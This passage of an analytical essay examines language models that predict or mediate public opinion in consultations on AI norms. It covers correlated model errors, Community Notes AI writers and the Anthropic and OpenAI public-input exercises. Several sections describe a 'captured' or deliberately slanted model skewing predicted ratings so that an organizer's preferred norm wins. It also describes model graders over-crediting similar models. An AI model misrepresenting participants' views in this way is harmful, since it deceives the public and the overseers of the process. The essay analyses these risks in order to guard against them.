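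Forecasting results look similar but are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation would exist even if the models had nothing in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the outcomes are "yes" and two programs pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 figure therefore isn't good evidence that the models make forecasts in similar ways.

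The same thing can happen in a consultation. If someone's essay skips a subject, every model lacks the same information, and averaging the models' guesses won't supply it. Spiro's results are stronger evidence of the problem, because all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 0.118, 0.071 and 0.140. Averaging their estimates would still give a figure about 0.11 too high, which is worse than using Claude alone.

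Models may also write similar statements. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents submit opinions for their users, propose consensus statements and rank one another's proposals. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, opinions within each discussion averaged 0.745 for the platform's own agents and 0.747 for agents that users ran elsewhere. Opinions based on an interview about the topic were more varied, at 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions by the platform's agents began with the same phrase.

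Low and colleagues presume that the outside agents used a wider range of models, but they didn't verify this, and only 33 opinions came from interviews. Still, the comparison suggests that an organizer who wants varied candidate statements might gain more by asking participants better questions than by adding models. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another far more than people's did.

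Shared errors also make one model a poor judge of another. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' exam answers, and the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. If a second model approves the predictions of an organizer's model, the approval may only mean that both make the same mistakes.

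### Models nominated by rival parties

An organizer could let opponents choose the models. Similarly, in commercial arbitration, each party often names one arbitrator and a neutral body names the third. For a norm on chatbot memory, a privacy group and a chatbot company might each nominate a model, and someone both accept could nominate a third. Each side would have a reason to look for errors in the predictions of the other's model, and neither could easily claim afterward that it had no say.

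The rule for combining predictions determines whether a party can gain by nominating a dishonest model. Suppose the neutral model predicts that a participant would rate A at 5 and B at 4. The party that prefers A nominates an honest model, which makes the same predictions, while the party that prefers B nominates one that predicts 0 for A and 6 for B. The average is 3.33 for A and 4.67 for B, so B wins. The median is still 5 for A and 4 for B, so A would win under that rule.

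If both parties nominate models that exaggerate in opposite directions, the median is always the neutral model's prediction, so whoever chose the neutral model has in effect chosen the extrapolator. To discourage exaggeration, the organizer could disqualify models that predict participants' real ratings badly, although a model could pass that test and still slant the few predictions that matter.

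It is also unclear who the parties are. An election has official candidates, but a consultation on AI norms may involve chatbot companies, privacy campaigners, teachers, and users willing to give up some privacy for convenience, so the organizer has to decide which of them may nominate a model. The nominated models may also share leanings that none of the parties noticed.

### Whether a fair voting rule absorbs bias

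In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) suggest that the voting rule can make up for inaccurate predictions. They simulated more than 50,000 voters across 363 voting scenarios, using data from US presidential elections and from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend part of the city's budget. They tested six language models separately, giving each a voter's survey answers and having it fill in a ballot, then compared the resulting ballots and winners with the real ones.

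Predictions for the US elections, which had only two options, matched individual choices 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, where voters had many projects to choose from, agreement with individual ballots averaged 5.7% for the actual vote and 28% for a hypothetical vote in a survey. Agreement on the winning projects averaged 69.9% under two proportional rules, 31.6% higher than under a rule that funds the most popular projects first. One of the proportional rules, the method of equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that voter supports.

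This is encouraging, but stable results aren't necessarily accurate. Equal shares funds many cheap projects, which need little support and tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the human voters, 84% of the winners stayed the same. A rule that ignored the ballots and always funded the same projects would produce perfect agreement between simulated and real voters' results. Majumdar and colleagues warn against comparing the rules too directly, because equal shares selects many more winners. When they counted only as many winners as the popularity rule selected, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

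The study also did not include a captured model that pushed every prediction toward one project. The greedy rule is proportional too, and it failed in the six-person example once the model was biased by a single point. A proportional rule may therefore limit the damage from scattered errors, but it can't detect when a group appears small only because the model has underrated its support.

### Competition judged by people

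In the fourth design, models write the statements and people choose among them by rating them. The largest working example is Community Notes, a program on the social network X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while leaving the ratings to people, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

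Using the program's public data from September 2025 to March 2026, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those displayed. Raters also distinguished between AI writers. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, but for two of the accounts the share was only 31.6% and 46.2%.

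AI and human writers often choose different posts, so it is better to compare their notes on the same posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes more favorably on average, though the advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07% against 18.02%), but the AI writer got access to posts later, so its notes collected fewer ratings.

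AI notes had a modest advantage when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The ratings were equal in 71.0% of those comparisons, the AI note did better in 15.8%, and the human note did better in 13.2%. Raters also complained more often that an AI note was unnecessary, for example because it corrected a joke.

Open competition hasn't prevented concentration. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reported that a single system wrote 52% of displayed notes in June. Its authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and the system is their own. Of the 65 accounts that began the admission process for AI writers, 32 published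 notes for rating and 19 were still active.

The company that runs the competition is therefore also its most successful contestant. Miller and colleagues say that their writer uses the same public interface and has to meet the same requirements as everyone else's, and they have released its code. Outsiders can also download the notes and ratings, as R Street and Indicator did for their analyses. The company discloses much more than most organizers do, but it still sets the rules of entry.

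Each new AI writer must submit 50 test notes, and a model trained on earlier notes and ratings scores them on whether they address the post without adding opinion. Five accounts failed this test. X also decides which posts AI writers can see and how many notes they may submit. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. These rules save raters' time, but they also reward writers whose notes already appeal to raters.

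Predictions also affect what people get to rate. Before submitting a note, SpaceXAI's note writer filters its drafts with models that predict whether raters will find them helpful. It then monitors the ratings and may delete a note after as few as three ratings if another model predicts it will fail. A consultation that borrowed this design could discard an unusual norm before the people who would support it had seen it.

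Checking also requires a competing entry. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written proposal. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors were satisfied with the AI note, but some may not have had time to write another.

People can't check norms against a source as they can fact-checks, and Community Notes relies on volunteers instead of a representative sample. An organizer could still separate writing from rating, as Community Notes does, by accepting statements from several developers' models, campaign groups and participants, then having a random sample of participants rate them without knowing who wrote which. A captured model could fill the pool with statements favoring one norm, but it couldn't fake the participants' ratings.

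### When the models disagree

If the organizer keeps using predictions, it needs to decide how to handle disagreements between models before it sees any. The models should all rate the same pool of statements, because otherwise their slates may differ only in wording. The organizer can then run the selection procedure separately with each model's predictions. In the six-person example, the procedure would select A and C with each of two accurate models, but B and B with the slanted one.

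Publishing all three slates is the easiest response and lets outsiders see how much the result depends on the model. But it doesn't settle which norms to adopt, and if the organizer decides, it can pick the slate it prefers. Deciding by a majority of models isn't safe either, as the vote on Colombian law showed.

If participants are still available, it is better to send them the disputed items. A consultation the size of the abortion pilot would have 100 participants and up to 3,500 predictions. If the models differed by two levels or more on 10% of those predictions, there would be up to 350 questions, or three or four per participant. At 20 seconds per question, each participant would need little more than a minute.

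If participants rate only the predictions on which the models disagree, they will miss errors the models share. For example, if two models are both wrong on the same 10% of predictions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, comparing them misses errors in 6% of all predictions. The organizer should also ask participants to rate a random sample of the predictions on which the models agree.

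Withholding the result is reasonable when the models return very different slates and nobody can ask the participants again. But if the organizer requires unanimity, a single captured model can block a norm by disagreeing. That would suit a developer whose current practice continues until a new norm replaces it. Requiring only four of five models to agree would prevent this, although two captured models could still block a norm.

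### Who chooses the panel

An organizer that uses several models gives up some control over each prediction but can choose which models to include and how to combine their predictions. With eight suitable models, there are 56 possible panels of three, and choosing between the average and the median makes 112 configurations. An organizer that wants norm B can look for two models that overrate it and add a respected third to make the panel look credible. It could also give some models more weight than others.

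Registering the panel and the combining rule in advance limits this search but doesn't stop an organizer from rehearsing on simulated essays. Drawing the panel at random after submissions close would make rehearsal less useful. Someone would still have to decide which models are eligible, and if most of them came from one developer, most of the panel usually would too.

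## Does language-model mediation concentrate or disperse organizers' power?

An organizer that chooses the models has a lot of power over the result, but so does one that hires people to do the same work. Survey writers decide which options to offer, facilitators decide whose remarks to follow up, and the staff who sort comments into themes decide which comments make the same point. A fair test of whether a language model concentrates power should use these people as the comparison.

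Revel and Pénigaud doubt that there is any raw public opinion for a consultation to report. Polling relies on the assumption that a small random sample can stand in for everyone, while Polis counts a statement as representative if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. The same public can look different under each method, and any answer used to check them would also depend on a procedure. This weakens the complaint that models distort something polls capture faithfully, but it also means that no organizer can claim its model has found what the public really wants. Revel and Pénigaud oppose letting such results settle binding decisions and warn against using them to justify decisions already made.

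### How a model differs from a facilitator

A language model with a single configuration applies the same slant to everybody. Suppose 100 human facilitators each lead one table, and each has a slant that typically shifts the table's result by one rating level. If their slants are independent, the average over all the tables will typically be off by only 1/√100 = 0.1 level. If a model with a one-level slant leads every table, the average will be off by the full level. Facilitators who attended the same briefing will share some of their slant, so the difference is smaller in practice. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two of them, their average would typically be off by √(0.3 + 0.7/100), or about 0.55 level.

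A model also makes it easier for organizers to use their discretion. An organizer who wants 100 facilitators to favor one norm has to tell them so, and any of them can refuse or talk to a journalist, whereas one person can change a model's prompt in a minute.

It is less clear that using a model makes the process harder to inspect. Participants can see a facilitator cut somebody off, but they can't see a model's prompt or staff sorting comments in a back office. Outsiders can rerun the model's work if the organizer gives them the logs and the model is still available, but nobody can rerun the staff's work to find out whether the same people would sort the comments the same way.

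The best evidence on the quality of mediation favors the model. Tessler and colleagues report that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators, and that the machine took seconds rather than minutes. Zaghouani puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at more than 56%. Tessler and colleagues still consider human mediators competitive in groups this small. The developers were also trying to be fair, so these results don't show what a model would do for an organizer who wasn't.

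### The case for concentration

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI in public deliberation but count concentrated power among its risks, because a few organizations control the systems. A city can choose from many human facilitators but only a few companies that supply the strongest models. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run a mediator.

Enríquez and colleagues reply that open-source platforms can let the communities that use them keep control. Deliberation.io lets communities adapt and audit its AI components, and Decidim gives the organizations that use it a say in how it develops. This is a good answer to concerns about who controls the procedure, but a weaker one to concerns about who controls the predictions, because an open platform can still send every essay to a closed model.

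People will also have less reason to challenge a slanted model if they trust it to be impartial. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments perceived its statements as more impartial than the human mediators'. Tessler and colleagues worry about the opposite reaction, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's results even when it does better than humans. Either reaction could occur whether or not the model is fair.

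Critics also object to consensus as a goal. Zaghouani summarizes three of their papers from 2025. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to deliberate on their own terms, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimize, the training data and the aggregation method each contain a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that treating political conflict as a technical problem depoliticizes it and cuts out the intermediaries between citizens and power, and that hiding how the system works is part of the same process.

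This could help an organizer. Suppose half the participants want chatbots to delete conversations by default and the other half want chatbots to keep them. Both halves may endorse the statement that users should control their data. That statement leaves the default open, so the company running the consultation can choose either one and cite the consultation as support.

The objection applies more strongly to the Habermas Machine than to the greedy rule, which gave each half of the six-person group its own norm. Tessler and colleagues also count a statement of where a group disagrees as "common ground", and such a statement could set the agenda for further talks. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject. Zaghouani would require every draft to list the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and would let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Human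 facilitators often seek consensus too, so the objection is mainly to that goal, which a language model makes easier to pursue with thousands of people.

Enríquez and colleagues report the most general case for concentration, which skeptics such as Allen and Weyl make. The skeptics argue that algorithms inevitably contain their creators' values and so create a new kind of technocratic control. They also argue that democracy requires communities to verify that a message represents their members, which becomes harder when a machine can produce unlimited text. Enríquez and colleagues answer that AI should help people express themselves and understand one another, not speak for them.

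That answer offers little support for an extrapolator, which has to speak for participants. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between AI that finds agreement among people's written positions and AI that writes the consensus statement. They think the second kind risks replacing deliberation. Generative queries are of that kind, so even people who favor AI in public deliberation have reason to be wary of them.

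### The case for dispersal

The strongest argument that language-model mediation disperses power is that participants can answer in their own words instead of choosing from the organizer's list of options. But the organizer still chooses the question, and its summaries and filters can leave out ideas.

Lower costs may matter more. According to Enríquez and colleagues, deliberative polls, which survey people before and after organized discussions, need trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants. Even well-funded ones therefore rarely include more than a few hundred people. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Town hall meetings favor people with free time and confidence over shift workers, parents with jobs and people who speak another language. When a language model translates, summarizes and moderates, adding a participant costs little more than the computing,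 and the price of computing needed for a given quality of work has been falling roughly tenfold a year.

The low cost of language-model mediation disperses power by letting more people take part in a given consultation and by letting groups that couldn't afford facilitators run their own consultations. A tenants' association could consult its members about a landlord's use of AI without waiting for the landlord to ask. But joining someone else's consultation doesn't give people control over its question, and an organizer can use the same savings to repeat a consultation until it gets the result it wants.

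Defenders also point out that software makes some choices explicit. A human mediator weighs majority and minority views by judgment, while the Habermas Machine uses a separate voting rule. Tessler and colleagues call this rule a transparent lever because an organizer can change it without changing the rest of the system. Small and colleagues made a related case for Polis in 2021. As Enríquez and colleagues describe it, the code that groups participants by opinion is open, so outsiders can verify how the platform identified consensus and minority views. Both arguments apply only to steps that follow fixed rules. Outsiders can't tell from the voting rule whether the predicted rankings it uses are accurate.

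Outsiders can also run rival analyses. Re-sorting thousands of comments used to take a team of people, but now a critic with a modest budget can run the same essays through another model and publish a different slate. An organizer that expects this has a reason to be careful, but the check depends on the organizer releasing the essays.

### Two consultations run by AI developers

Two exercises by chatbot companies show how these arguments work in practice. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a public process that the company ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that experiments with public input on AI. Participants helped write a constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models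 should behave.

The table is based on the companies' own accounts, except for the specific changes that OpenAI adopted or declined. Those come from two secondhand summaries that agree with each other, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

| Decision | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Anthropic and its partner asked for rules for a chatbot and supplied 21 example statements | OpenAI chose the prompts and the answers to compare |
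| Participants | About 1,000 US adults who had recently discussed and read about generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| Their task | They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes | They ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, gave reasons, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer |
| Models and software | Polis grouped people by their votes; Anthropic describes no language model predicting votes | Models wrote the answers, ranked them according to the Model Spec and proposed changes |
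| From input to rules | Staff removed, merged and reworded statements | A researcher and a model each proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review decided |
| Adopted | A public constitution, which Anthropic used to train an experimental model | A clearer rule on political content for broad audiences, among other changes |
| Declined | Statements with little support, or with support in only one of two opinion groups | More tailored political content; OpenAI postponed a decision on erotica for adults |

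### What Anthropic's staff decided

Anthropic's exercise is a useful baseline because people did the work that a language model would do in an extrapolation system, and they had a great deal of discretion. For example, the company wanted a representative sample of US adults, but it invited only people who picked generative AI as a topic they had recently discussed and read about. Anthropic had a good reason for this screen, since pilot participants without that background were confused and wrote off-topic statements. But the screen also excluded people who would be affected by chatbots and hadn't yet taken an interest in them.

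The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, and those about product features instead of values. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with some of the removals. One was a proposal to keep AI from people with a criminal record.

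Staff then removed more duplicates and combined similar statements, partly because Anthropic's existing constitution had only 58 principles and nobody knew how training would work with a much longer one. They turned three statements prohibiting racism, sexism and discrimination by AI into one principle, an instruction to choose the response that shows the least of them. Anthropic considered a template that would have kept the public's wording, but stayed close to a style that had worked before. It admits that keeping duplicates might have represented majority opinion better.

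The consensus requirement removed the clearest disagreement. One statement put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic left both out because neither had enough support in both opinion groups. A proportional rule might have kept them, if each had enough supporters, and shown that the public was divided. The objection that Volpe and others raise to language models therefore applies equally to a process in which people voted and staff edited.

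Anthropic also had discretion over training. It trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, using the same prompts for both. It later said that reusing the prompts was likely a mistake, because there may have been none relevant to some of the public principles. Participants can therefore get a principle into the constitution and still have little effect on the chatbot. About half the concepts and values in the two constitutions overlapped. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, but the two models reflected similar political views.

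Anthropic disclosed all these choices and released the data and code from before and after processing. Outsiders can therefore merge the statements differently and see what constitution results, but they can't reproduce the staff's judgment.

### What OpenAI's models decided

OpenAI gave language models a much larger role. In *CoVal*, it drew the prompts from 12 Model Spec principles that it thought people could reasonably see differently, rather than asking participants to comment on the Model Spec itself (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). A model wrote several viewpoints on the ideal answer to each prompt, then wrote answers to match. Participants could explain themselves freely, but the answers they ranked were all written by OpenAI's models. The exercise that relied more on language models therefore gave participants less control over the options than the one in which they wrote and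 voted on statements.

OpenAI compared participants' rankings with the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI took this as broad support for the Model Spec, but it also notes that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Having the model rank the answers without the Model Spec would help separate the two influences, but OpenAI's announcement reports no such comparison.

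OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the researcher-led version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated version missed. OpenAI expects the researcher-led version to scale poorly to more people and warns that the automated version's results can change with the underlying model.

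Neither version was final, because internal reviewers weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the data couldn't show. Many participants wanted chatbots to write more tailored political content, according to OwnYourAI, but OpenAI declined because of the danger of large-scale individual targeting. That seems sensible, since participants judged one answer at a time and had no reason to think about millions of them. The refusal also shows that OpenAI held the power, and LLMBase concludes that the provider, not the surveyed public, has the ultimate authority.

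OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it concedes that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find those parts hard to interpret. Hitzig and colleagues later tested criteria for good answers, collected in the first study, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Scores based on these criteria matched an individual's preference in just over 60% of comparisons and the order of the group's average ranking in about 75%. The researchers didn't ask participants about the changes to the Model Spec.

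Those scores show how a technical choice can favor the organizer's ideas. Participants in the first study rated six supplied criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own, which nobody else saw. In the fuller version of the dataset, a criterion contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

If 16 people give a supplied criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 6 contributes 6, and a rating of 10 would raise that only to 10. There is good reason to give more weight to criteria that more people have rated, but here the organizer decided which criteria those would be. A shorter version of the data keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views among participants. They released both versions, so critics can use a different formula.

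Both developers decided for themselves what to ask and what to do with the answers, and the two exercises suggest that these decisions affected the balance of power more than the use of a language model did. Because different companies ran the exercises, comparing them can't isolate the effect of using a model. Heavier use of models didn't bring in more people, since both exercises had about 1,000 participants.

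### Whether participants notice a slant

Participants generally report good experiences with AI mediation. Tessler and colleagues report that, in surveys after the Habermas Machine experiments, people mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. On a Stanford platform for deliberative polling, people rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one. But both systems were attempts at fair mediation, so these results don't show whether participants would have noticed unfair mediation.

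The closest evidence on whether people would notice a slanted model comes from experiments with chatbots that took sides. Enríquez and colleagues report that participants saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. The agreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. If the same happens in consultations, people whose views a slanted model favors won't notice the slant. The people it disadvantages may complain, but they would probably also complain about a fair result that went against them. Organizers therefore can't rely on satisfaction or complaints to judge whether a consultation was fair.

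Presentation can also change how fair a process seems. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt better represented, and thought the procedure fairer, when the comments they read began with views like their own and moved to different ones. An organizer could use this ordering to make people more receptive to opposing arguments, or to make a slanted process more acceptable.

A slanted draft might even change the opinions of the people who later vote on it. Groups in the Habermas Machine experiments were less divided after deliberating, so some members had changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between these changes and bias in the machine's statements. That is reassuring about a mediator designed to be fair, but it doesn't rule out an effect from one slanted on purpose. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which messages written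 by language models shifted people's policy views as much as messages written by humans did. A verification vote among people who haven't seen the drafts before would reduce this risk.

It has not been established whether anyone has deliberately captured a real consultation. Experiments on models, prompts and voting rules show only that capture is possible. The accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises contain no sign of deliberate capture, but the organizers wrote both accounts themselves, and a captured extrapolator might leave no trace that participants could recognize. The millions of fake comments on net neutrality are a well-documented abuse of a real consultation, but they came from outsiders rather than the organizer and didn't require control of a model that predicted anyone's views.
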